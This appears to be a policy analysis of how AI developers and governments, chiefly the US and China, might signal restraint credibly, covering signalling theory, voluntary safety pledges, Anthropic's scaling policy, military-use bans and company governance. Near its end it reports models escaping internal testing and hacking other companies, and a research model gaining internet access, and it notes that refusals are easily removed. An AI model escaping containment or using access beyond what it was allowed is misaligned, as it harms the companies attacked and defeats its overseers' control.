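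An upfront act can still distinguish a hostile actor from a benign one if the hostile actor would lose more by it. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives the examples of cutting military spending and passing up easy chances to expand. A state that never meant to expand gives up much less by doing either than one that did.

The expected penalty depends on how many hostile developers the inspectors catch. If they catch only half, it falls to 20, which is less than 25, so hostile developers sign too. The same promise can therefore be good evidence in a country with strong inspections and nearly worthless in one without them.

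The example assumes that a hostile developer gains nothing from trust it cannot exploit. If it could instead earn 10 honestly, it would sign the promise and keep it. The government could not tell which developers were hostile, but none of them would do the harm. Patell and Guest find that penalties usually work this way. In their model, a penalty larger than the prize restrains both kinds of state. It reveals which state is aggressive only if that state would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. A government that mainly wants to avoid harm should be content with restraint, as long as the penalty stays larger than the prize.

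### Four kinds of cost

In the standard vocabulary, a developer that pays for the laboratory is sinking costs, and one that accepts the penalty is tying its hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) drew this distinction for national leaders, who tie their hands when they make a public commitment that would embarrass them if they broke it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) showed that the distinction combines two questions: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The possible answers give four combinations, and Fearon had named two. CSET found examples of all four in AI.

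| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Whether later conduct changes the cost | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | When it sends the signal | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, because it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres |
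| Reducible costs | When it sends the signal | Yes, because it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

Most real signals mix these costs. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, Quek writes, the construction is a sunk cost, while guarding and staffing the base are installment costs. Installments look more demanding than a single payment because they go on for years, but the sender may stop paying. A developer could promise ten years of chip accounting and cancel it in the third year. Even if it kept paying, five yearly installments of 1 would work like the laboratory that cost 5, and a hostile developer would pay them too.

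Reducible costs are the least intuitive of the four. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters. It pays for them now, and if war comes they offset some of that expense by saving lives. War would now do the government less harm, so its threat to fight is more believable. President Kennedy did something similar in October 1962 when he evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo in Cuba.

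A shelter makes a threat more credible, but a sender who wants to reassure a rival needs the opposite, a cost it recovers only by doing no harm. Patell and Guest suggest *escrow*, in which an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it if the sender keeps its promise. In the example, the developer would deposit 40 and lose it if inspectors found a breach. The expected costs are still 2 and 30, but nobody has to collect the money from an unwilling company.

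CSET's example of a reducible cost is less reassuring. A developer that spends money to make its models easier to interpret may recover the expense because the models fail less often. But a hostile developer also wants reliable models and would recover just as much, so a government can learn little about a developer's intentions from this spending.

A signal can also hurt its sender in ways the sender never planned. CSET notes that when the US government promotes "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights and privacy, it risks alienating partners who do not share those values and being accused of hypocrisy. These risks are real, but Beijing learns little from them about whether Washington would use AI against China, because a government that planned to do so might accept them just as readily.

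### Building trust in stages

No court can reliably penalize the United States or China. Kydd's solution is for rivals to build trust in stages. They cooperate on something of moderate importance, see what the other side does, and only then risk something vital.

Yoder and Haynes describe this as a game of two rounds. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and their rewards depend on their type:

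| | Both cooperate | It exploits the other's cooperation | Neither cooperates | The other exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign player | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile player | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Both types suffer equally if the other side exploits them, but only the hostile type prefers exploitation to cooperation. Suppose each player thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is benign, and the first round is worth half as much as the second. A benign player expects a total payoff of 0.2 over the two rounds if it cooperates at the start and 0.1 if it doesn't. A hostile player expects 0.1 if it pretends to be benign and 0.2 if it exploits the other side at once, so each player's first move reveals its type.

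If the first round were worth a tenth as much as the second, the hostile player would expect 0.34 from pretending and 0.04 from exploiting, so it would behave well and wait. If the two rounds were worth the same, a benign player would be too frightened to cooperate. With these rewards and this level of trust, the first round separates hostile players from benign ones when it is worth between 40 and 67 per cent as much as the second. At 10 per cent trust, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 per cent. Some range always works, which is why Kydd concluded that benign states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first.

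For AI, two governments might begin by sharing unpublished test results for models about to go on sale. These results would be valuable enough to tempt a government to cheat, but not so valuable that cheating would ruin the other side. Exchanging public statements would be too small a start, since a hostile government would lose nothing by joining in. It would be too much to begin by giving each other's inspectors full access to the most powerful models.

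Offensive realists argue that states can hardly ever find such a middle ground, so they must assume the worst about each other. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found some support for both views. Benign players identified each other best when the first round had middling stakes, as Kydd predicted. But the effect was much smaller than the model implied, and benign pairs still often failed to cooperate. Players who began with less trust also found it considerably harder to cooperate, although in theory smaller first steps should have made up for this. That is discouraging for Washington and Beijing, which start with little trust and, unlike the players, have no table showing each other's rewards.

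### When AI raises the prize

The theory so far assumes that the value of exploiting trust is fixed, but Patell and Guest argue that AI could change it enormously. They consider a future in which the United States gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, which would let it secure the outcomes it wants in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that anyone knows whether this is possible. But a rival that believed it was coming might attack first, so the United States would have reason to show *restraint*, meaning that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy.

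The first obstacle is the *power shift problem*. A signal has to be credible about how the sender will behave once it is much stronger. Suppose AI progress raises the value of exploiting trust from 25 to 100 for the hostile developer. It still expects a penalty of 30, so it now signs the promise and expects a net gain of 70. The same promise no longer restrains the hostile developer or distinguishes it from a benign one.

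The government could demand a larger penalty. With the same inspectors, a penalty of 140 would cost the hostile developer an expected 105 and the benign one 7, so it would work again. If the prize rose to 150, however, the penalty would have to exceed 200, and the risk of an accident would then cost a benign developer more than the 10 it gains from being trusted. With a prize of 150 or more, no penalty would work unless the inspectors got better.

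In practice penalties would probably fail sooner, because someone has to impose them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if breaking it benefited the country. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which matters less to a state that no longer needs them. Even a dominant country might care about its reputation, so there would be some penalty, but Patell and Guest think it would be too small to make a promise credible by itself.

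The state's power to compel a private developer adds a further complication. If the home government takes a model and uses it against a rival, the company may bear the penalty while the government gets the benefit, and even a fine large enough to ruin the company might hardly concern the government.

The *type shift problem* is that the sender's intentions can change, so a signal that was honest when sent can be misleading a few years later. Most signalling models assume that a benign actor stays benign, but a government's leaders can change their minds or be replaced. Patell and Guest recall the adage that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and a rival may well expect overwhelming power to make a restrained country more aggressive.

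They express the danger as a limit on how much change a rival can tolerate:

chance that the sender turns hostile ≤ cost of fighting now ÷ cost of being overpowered later

If the rival would lose 20 by fighting now and 100 by being overpowered, it should hold back as long as it thinks the chance of a change is no more than 20 per cent. If it would lose 400 by being overpowered, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance is no more than 5 per cent.

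The formula assumes that nothing would restrain the sender once its intentions had changed. In the developer example, the penalty would still restrain a newly hostile developer while the prize was 25, because the developer would expect to lose 30 by breaking its promise. Once the prize reached 100, the penalty would no longer be enough. A large power shift therefore makes it much more important to know who will be in charge later. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy can help a little, because each meeting gives a rival new evidence about what the other side wants.

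### Taking the option away

A big enough prize can outweigh any penalty, so Patell and Guest add *foreclosure guarantees*, which remove the option of doing harm. If a developer cannot exploit its access, the value of doing so falls to zero, whether it was 25 or 100 before. A later change of leadership would not bring the option back.

One version would guarantee that an AI system lacks dangerous abilities, such as carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Another would leave the abilities in place but make the system refuse to use them, even for its own operator.

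Neither is possible with much confidence today. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's trained parameters can cheaply remove its refusals. A rival would have to check the models it knew about and also confirm that there were no secret ones, which is harder. The guarantee would have to cover inventions too, because a model that refused to attack anyone might still help design an ordinary weapon. It would also have to extend to any new models that the first one helped build. Blocking all of this could stop AI from doing much useful science, and making a model's goals permanent would leave no way to correct them if they turned out to be wrong.

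Patell and Guest also discuss *active shields*, weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. The weapon would have to detect an attack without human input, and both sides would have reason to deceive it. A simpler rule might be easier to trust. For example, a missile could disable itself if it entered a particular country's airspace, which would only require it to track its location. States already lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, though those locks restrain individual officers rather than the government that owns the weapons. Shields would reassure a rival only if they made up enough of the arsenal.

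Escrow would be weaker than foreclosure but might be easier to arrange. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A restrained United States would give up relatively little under this arrangement. An aggressive one might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to attack the host and its real target at the same time. The chips might also become trivial to the United States if AI made it vastly richer, so Patell and Guest speculate about depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such mechanisms today.

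Developers can already remove an option in one modest way, by getting flaws fixed in software their rivals also use, as in Project Glasswing. A fix does not depend on the company's future leaders, and rivals can confirm for themselves that they have installed it.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

How far a rival can be reassured depends heavily on what it already believes. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, Patell and Guest think the available measures would probably not reassure it fully. They consider this an unusually hard case. A real government would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it to destroy anyone.

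Suppose Beijing put those chances at 50, 60 and 80 per cent, each assuming the earlier events had happened. The overall danger would be 24 per cent, just above the 20 per cent it could tolerate in the earlier calculation. If American signals lowered the last figure from 80 to 60 per cent, the danger would fall to 18 per cent and Beijing would be better off waiting. If Beijing were certain about the first two, the signals would have to lower the last figure to 20 per cent. So an imperfect signal can sometimes prevent a war, even though the rival still thinks hostility more likely than not.

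Temporary reassurance may also be enough. A rival that expects to catch up in five years needs to feel safe only until then.

Patell and Guest recommend combining several weak measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording of such a law would matter, because one earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week. That definition might exclude an AI attack that involved no soldiers and lasted only a few hours.

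Some of these steps could backfire. If the Pentagon announced new limits on secret weapons derived from AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest judge that the benefits probably outweigh this risk, but that depends on how the rival reacts. Experiments suggest that people often react to costly signals differently than theory predicts.

### How people read costly signals

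*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three controlled experiments on sunk costs. Players randomly assigned a strong motive to stand firm were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts. Senders expected paying to make the other side give way, but in Quek's later account, receivers were equally likely to yield whether or not the sender had paid. Among participants online, 51 per cent yielded to threats that cost nothing, as did 56 per cent in a laboratory at MIT.

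In the later study, Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory. Quek varied the kind of cost and set it at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat.

| Kind of cost | Average rating at a cost of 0 | At a cost of 2 | At a cost of 10 |
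|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small costs helped only when the sender could recover them. Even the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 for installment costs was small enough to be chance. If AI pledges worked the same way, a developer that made a gesture with a small cost might be no more reassuring than one that simply gave its word.

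The first column gives reason for caution, because all four groups in it read about a threat that cost nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of a high sunk cost, so the wording of the description seems to have strongly affected the ratings. The study was also about threats, and people may judge an offer of peace differently.

*Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, suggests that people believe hostile signals more readily than conciliatory ones. Participants took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. A government that read AI developers this way would take one alarming release more seriously than several generous ones.

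People's existing views also affect what they accept as evidence. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) examined this in two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The Americans most likely to change their minds in response to signals that required a sacrifice were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinions further apart. Suspicious participants gave the signals less weight as evidence. Different starting points alone would not explain the wider gap, since under Bayes' rule the same signal should multiply everyone's odds that Iran was sincere by the same amount. An American developer that makes a real sacrifice may therefore reassure only the Chinese officials who already trusted it, and a Chinese developer would face the same difficulty with American officials.

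A good record may help where a single gesture does not. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) starts from the observation that a threat works only if the target believes that giving in will spare it. In 2003, before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme, Muammar al-Gaddafi repeatedly sought assurances from Washington that it would not try to overthrow him, and he received them. In 2011 the United States intervened against his government. Similarly, a Chinese developer that Washington threatens with sanctions for copying American models has little reason to stop if it expects to be sanctioned whatever it does.

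Cebul and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China, varying China's power and its record of restraint after earlier demands. Participants judged whether China would still contest the American military presence if the United States gave in. In the regressions in the appendix, greater Chinese power lowered the credibility of China's assurances by between 0.18 and 0.28, while a record of restraint raised it by between 0.29 and 0.35. A good record therefore roughly offset the effect of greater power, or slightly more than offset it. This offers some comfort to a developer that is becoming more powerful, provided it began behaving well before others had reason to fear it.

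Participants in these experiments judged states or other players, not companies. Unlike a state, a company can be sold, go bankrupt or receive orders from a government. People might discount a company's promise because they assume the company only wants money, or trust it more because the company has customers to lose. The results are evidence about how people react to costs and reputations in general, but they can't be used to estimate how much a safety pledge from Anthropic would reassure the Chinese government, or how much one from Zhipu would reassure the American government.

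Ordinary citizens do not decide foreign policy, either. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* partly addresses this with an experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how the members judged a country's resolve, as they did with the public. How much the members believed the signals depended more on their views of foreign policy than on their political or military experience, so a developer could not count on experienced officials to judge its signals more fairly.

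Officials usually judge a developer's intentions in groups, which may make them harder to persuade. Kertzer describes a large experiment in which groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed those estimates less when given new information. Whether groups are equally slow to revise a belief that someone is hostile remains untested. If they are, a developer would do better to open its records before a foreign security council discusses the company than to make a larger concession afterwards.

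## What developers' own commitments reveal

In October 2023 CSET compared how two American developers had tried to show that they took safety seriously. OpenAI had published a *system card* with GPT-4 that March, a long document about the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar product. CSET thought the delay was the better signal because Anthropic gave up revenue by waiting, while OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT four months before GPT-4 had overshadowed the system card. Orland (2023) quotes the controversial line in which CSET credited Anthropic with avoiding "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur.

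Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report, sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) relays her account that Altman then lied to other directors to get her removed, while the board was already discussing whether to dismiss him. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative (The Decoder, *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*). Toner also said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A foreign ministry could easily miss much more than these directors, who had the power to dismiss the chief executive.

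The case for the delay has grown a little stronger since. In February 2026 Amodei said Anthropic had an early Claude before ChatGPT appeared and held it back for fear of starting an arms race, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and thought the world had probably gained a few months. But an analyst abroad in 2022 could not have seen the unreleased model, and even later had only Anthropic's word for why it waited. A young company might also have waited because it lacked the computers to serve millions of customers, or because a reputation for caution would help it recruit. The system card cost OpenAI much less, but anybody could read it and then try GPT-4 themselves.

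Developers now sometimes combine restraint with disclosure. *The Deferral Trap* notes that when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also published a 244-page system card. A commitment to either restraint or disclosure is more likely to distinguish benign developers from hostile ones if somebody could see a breach and would punish it, and if the developer cannot change the terms alone.

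| Commitment | Who could see a breach | Who would punish it | Can the developer rewrite it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Outsiders, if the company publishes what it did | Critics and customers, perhaps a government | No, but it can stop keeping it |
| Safety framework | Mostly staff and directors | The board, and regulators where the law requires a framework | Usually |
| Usage policy | The developer, if it can see what customers do | The developer | Yes, unless the terms are in a contract |
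| Ownership and board structure | Investors and directors | Courts and regulators | Not always |
| Rules for model behaviour | Anyone, for public models | Critics and customers | Yes |
| Pause or delayed release | Mostly staff | Usually nobody | Yes |

### Promises to the White House and in China

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased models from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all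 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, and Apple scored lowest, at 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores they describe.

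A zero means a company published no adequate evidence, though it may still have done the work. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their security private even when it is excellent, and more so when it is poor. A Chinese analyst trying to judge how easy an American model is to steal would therefore learn very little from the zeros.

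The high scores also need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-made images and sound, partly because those that made no such models passed automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but doing so also helps them promote their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let American officials test their models. Those agreements may reassure foreign governments less than the American government.

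The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything, because companies might have done the same work without them. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, asks how a signal can remain a reliable sign of good behaviour once companies know what observers reward. If a scorecard became important enough, companies would learn to publish the documents that earn points, and the scores would rise whether or not the models became safer.

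In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed a similar set of AI Safety Commitments organised by an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and study the risks of the most advanced AI.

Outsiders know much less about how well the Chinese companies have kept these promises. DeepSeek has published some safety testing, and its 2025 *Nature* paper rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek a failing grade. The index also failed xAI and the French company Mistral, and concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem. The institute applied its own standards, so the grade does not show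 which of the December 2024 promises, if any, DeepSeek had broken.

Mistral complained that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). DeepSeek could make the same argument. That argument would be a fair defence against some low marks, but it wouldn't reassure a government worried about users who don't want any controls.

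Chinese signatories may be under more pressure to comply than American ones, because the officials behind the alliance can hurt a company's business, while the administration that collected the American pledges has since left office. But Chinese officials would presumably enforce the promises that mattered to Beijing, and Americans might never hear about a breach or its punishment.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

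A safety framework sets out what a developer will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic promised stricter safeguards as its models reached set levels of capability. It wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

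On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that the capability levels had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before the slower laboratory studies finished. The American government had also shown little interest in safety rules, and one company could not build some of the later safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described the strictest standard of protection against theft as "currently not possible".

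Anthropic argued mainly that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral promises if "competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They largely accept the argument about competition, and think an honest policy is better than one the company would not follow. The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. And it was weaker than it looked, because from the second version onwards a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent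 ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have seen the old pledge as "binding ourselves to the mast".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two promises to delay *highly capable* models, which could fit two years of AI progress at the earlier pace into one year. Anthropic will delay such a model until it has a strong argument that the model is safe, provided there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has the dangers under control and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

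The first promise would apply when an American lead might frighten Beijing most. But Anthropic would judge for itself whether it was ahead, and it could resume once it no longer thought so. The second would require strong evidence about the safety measures of any Chinese developer at the same level, which American intelligence agencies would have trouble getting. If Zhipu or DeepSeek reached that level, it could help make the second promise apply by letting outsiders check its safeguards.

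Hardly anyone outside Anthropic can enforce the policy. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. The chief executive and one other officer usually decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require frameworks of this kind, but Anthropic complies with them through a separate document. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy between April and the end of May. Outsiders could see the marked changes in each version but could not block them.

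The policy was also a poor guide to what Anthropic did next. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from the February version. Six weeks later, the company withheld Mythos because of the model's hacking ability.

The Pentagon probably didn't force Anthropic to drop the pause pledge, though a Chinese analyst might conclude that it did, because Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use on the same day. Anthropic must have started work on such a long policy well before then, and the pledge had nothing to do with the two bans that Hegseth wanted removed.

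Competition is a more plausible explanation, though it does not settle whether Anthropic had been sincere. Suppose 60 per cent of sincere companies and 80 per cent of insincere ones would drop such a pledge under this much pressure. An analyst who had put the chance of insincerity at 30 per cent should then raise it to about 36 per cent. Anthropic later called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. That call fits the company's account of itself, but Anthropic risked little by making it, since a collective pause would have left the company near the front.

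According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some decided that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. On 18 November, before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and said it "is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also lists Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos.

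Some signatories run AI companies and may have commercial reasons to criticise Anthropic. But they disagree so much about AI that one shared motive is unlikely to explain all the signatures. Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length, so "quietly" is the wrong word for it. The word better suits an earlier case that *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under its third level of safeguards without publicly defining the fourth, although it had promised to do so by then. The complaint about branding also has some support. When a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in September 2026, the company defended itself by citing its scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

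The criticism shows that weakening a pledge can harm a developer, which makes pledges somewhat more believable. But a company that never promised to pause cannot be accused of weakening that promise, so other developers may decide it is safer to promise less.

### Bans on military use

A foreign government will probably care more about whether a developer will work for the armed forces than about most of its safety promises. Developers limit such work in their usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. DeepSeek's early model licence also forbade all military use, but in January 2025 the company released R1 under a standard open-source licence with no such ban.

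These changes have ordinary explanations. An American executive may sincerely believe that democracies need the best AI, and may also want a large government contract. DeepSeek probably wanted a licence that programmers already knew. But none of the companies needed anyone else's permission to drop its ban, so a rival should give little weight to a ban that is still in force. A ban is better evidence if the company has kept it despite a large offer from its home country's military. Anthropic did this with its two remaining bans in its dispute with the Pentagon, though it could not directly see whether the military was observing them.

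### Who controls the company

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. According to Fortune, the structure described in the filing gives ordinary shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold stock in the company. A single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The seven founders hold that share through a company of their own, and they lose that control once the number of them remaining in the company has been below three for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote.

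This is better evidence than a blog post because investors and regulators could sue Anthropic for misdescribing the arrangement. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that nobody can take over Anthropic just by buying its shares on the market, and could also expect its aims to change less than those of a company whose investors can replace the board.

A structure that protects the founders' aims does not show what those aims are. The founders may want to protect a mission from investors who care only about profit, or they may just want to stay in charge, as founders of other technology companies have. Stability may not reassure Beijing, since Amodei wants tighter limits on China and the structure helps people who share his views keep control.

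The Trust is also harder to judge than the founders' vote. Its power has no end date, but the company's rules allow amendments. *What could be more topical on the EAF* reports that critics described Anthropic's governance as weak, opaque and subject to investors' influence even before the filing. The trustees hold no stock, and their legal powers may not be enough if they ever oppose staff and investors who stand to make fortunes.

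OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but Microsoft pressed for his return and staff threatened to leave en masse. He came back, and only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed on the new board. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, later wrote that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, according to Hetzner. They were hardly neutral, since they had lost their own fight with the company, but they had also tried to make self-governance work from the inside.

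Neither trustees nor founders can exempt a company from its government's demands. At DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng has kept firm control, but a state fund has acquired voting rights. An American analyst could be confident that Liang would stay in charge and still not know whether his wishes or the government's would prevail in a crisis.

### Sovereignty in a model's rules

Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications. This would build on pledges the United States has already made in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué, a 1972 joint statement with China. Developers would train their models to follow the new rule, for instance by having people rate sample answers and rewarding the model for the answers that comply.

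Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on what the rule meant. It would presumably stop a model from helping to overthrow a foreign government. It is less clear whether the rule would forbid spying, which states routinely do to each other. Agreeing on how it applied to Taiwan would be harder still. In the Shanghai Communiqué, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, but did not endorse it. If an American model helped Taiwan plan its defence, Beijing could call this a violation of Chinese sovereignty, and Washington would disagree.

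Chinese officials could check some of this from abroad if they had access to the public model. They could read the rules, then ask the model to plan an attack on a foreign power grid, try different disguises for the request, and see how often it refused. But they would also need to rule out secret models and find out whether the American military and intelligence agencies were using the same model and whether anyone had retrained it. They could not learn any of this by testing the public version, which is the one Washington would be least likely to use in an attack.

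A developer could rewrite the rule overnight or leave it out of a version made for the government. The Pentagon could make its removal a condition of a contract, as it tried to do with Anthropic's bans. Patell and Guest suggest institutional safeguards to make such a rule harder to remove. Congress might, for example, require a developer to give public notice before changing the rule for any customer, including the government. Beijing would then learn of any change, but only if the government obeyed the law and had no secret model.

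A Chinese clause would have similar weaknesses. Chinese rules already require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so officials influence what models will refuse to do. They could waive a clause about foreign sovereignty when it became inconvenient. Users could also remove the clause from an open-weight model.

Patell and Guest think a sovereignty clause would be a useful signal even if Americans could easily get around it. The signal would probably be weak, because a government that planned to attack its rivals would lose little by accepting a rule it could remove in private. The clause might do more good as an ordinary safeguard, since a model that usually refused to help attack another country could at least hinder criminals and officials acting without permission.

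### Pauses and delayed releases

In July 2026, news broke that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal testing and hacked other companies, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the episode. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

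The September halt was probably a substantial sacrifice for OpenAI, even though 11 days is only about 3 per cent of a year. A foreign analyst could infer that the company can stop its most important work, and that its managers will do so when a model gets past its restrictions. That is useful to know because no agreement to slow down could work with a developer that couldn't stop.

The halt is much weaker evidence that OpenAI is benign. A developer that wanted to use AI as a weapon would also stop training a model it could not contain. OpenAI may have wanted to protect the public, repair a fault in an expensive product, or persuade regulators that they did not need to step in. The halt also signaled danger, because it showed that a model had again gone somewhere it was not supposed to.

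Foreign governments could not easily check whether OpenAI had stopped the training. The company could have used the same chips to serve customers, so its data centres might have drawn almost as much power as before. If it had restarted the training after three days, some of its staff would have known, but officials in Beijing probably would not. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume.

Delayed releases are easier to see, but outsiders may not know who chose the delay. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI initially offered its GPT-5.6 models only to "a small group of trusted partners". Chatham House reports that the US government had applied pressure over the models on security grounds. A Chinese analyst who treated the delay as proof of OpenAI's restraint might have been crediting the company with the government's caution. American analysts should be equally careful about Zhipu's two-week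 delay of GLM-5.3, since Chinese officials could have asked for it without anyone abroad hearing about it.

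## What disclosure and outside testing can show a foreign government

A foreign government can't easily tell whether a developer is keeping its promises, but it can still learn a good deal about the developer's models. Developers publish reports and admit to accidents. Government institutes run tests, laws require companies to file documents, employees talk, and some companies let anyone download the model.

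| Channel | Who decides what comes out | What a foreign government can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model report | The developer | Whether a public model performs as described | Unreleased models and unflattering tests |
| Incident disclosure | The developer, or the victim | Whether its own computer logs agree | Accidents with no outside witness |
| Government test | The institute, on terms the developer accepts | An independent measurement | Results the institute keeps confidential |
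| Legal filing | Lawmakers and regulators | Usually only the public version | Whatever the company may black out |
| Whistleblower | One employee | Documents, if there are any | Everything outside that person's job |
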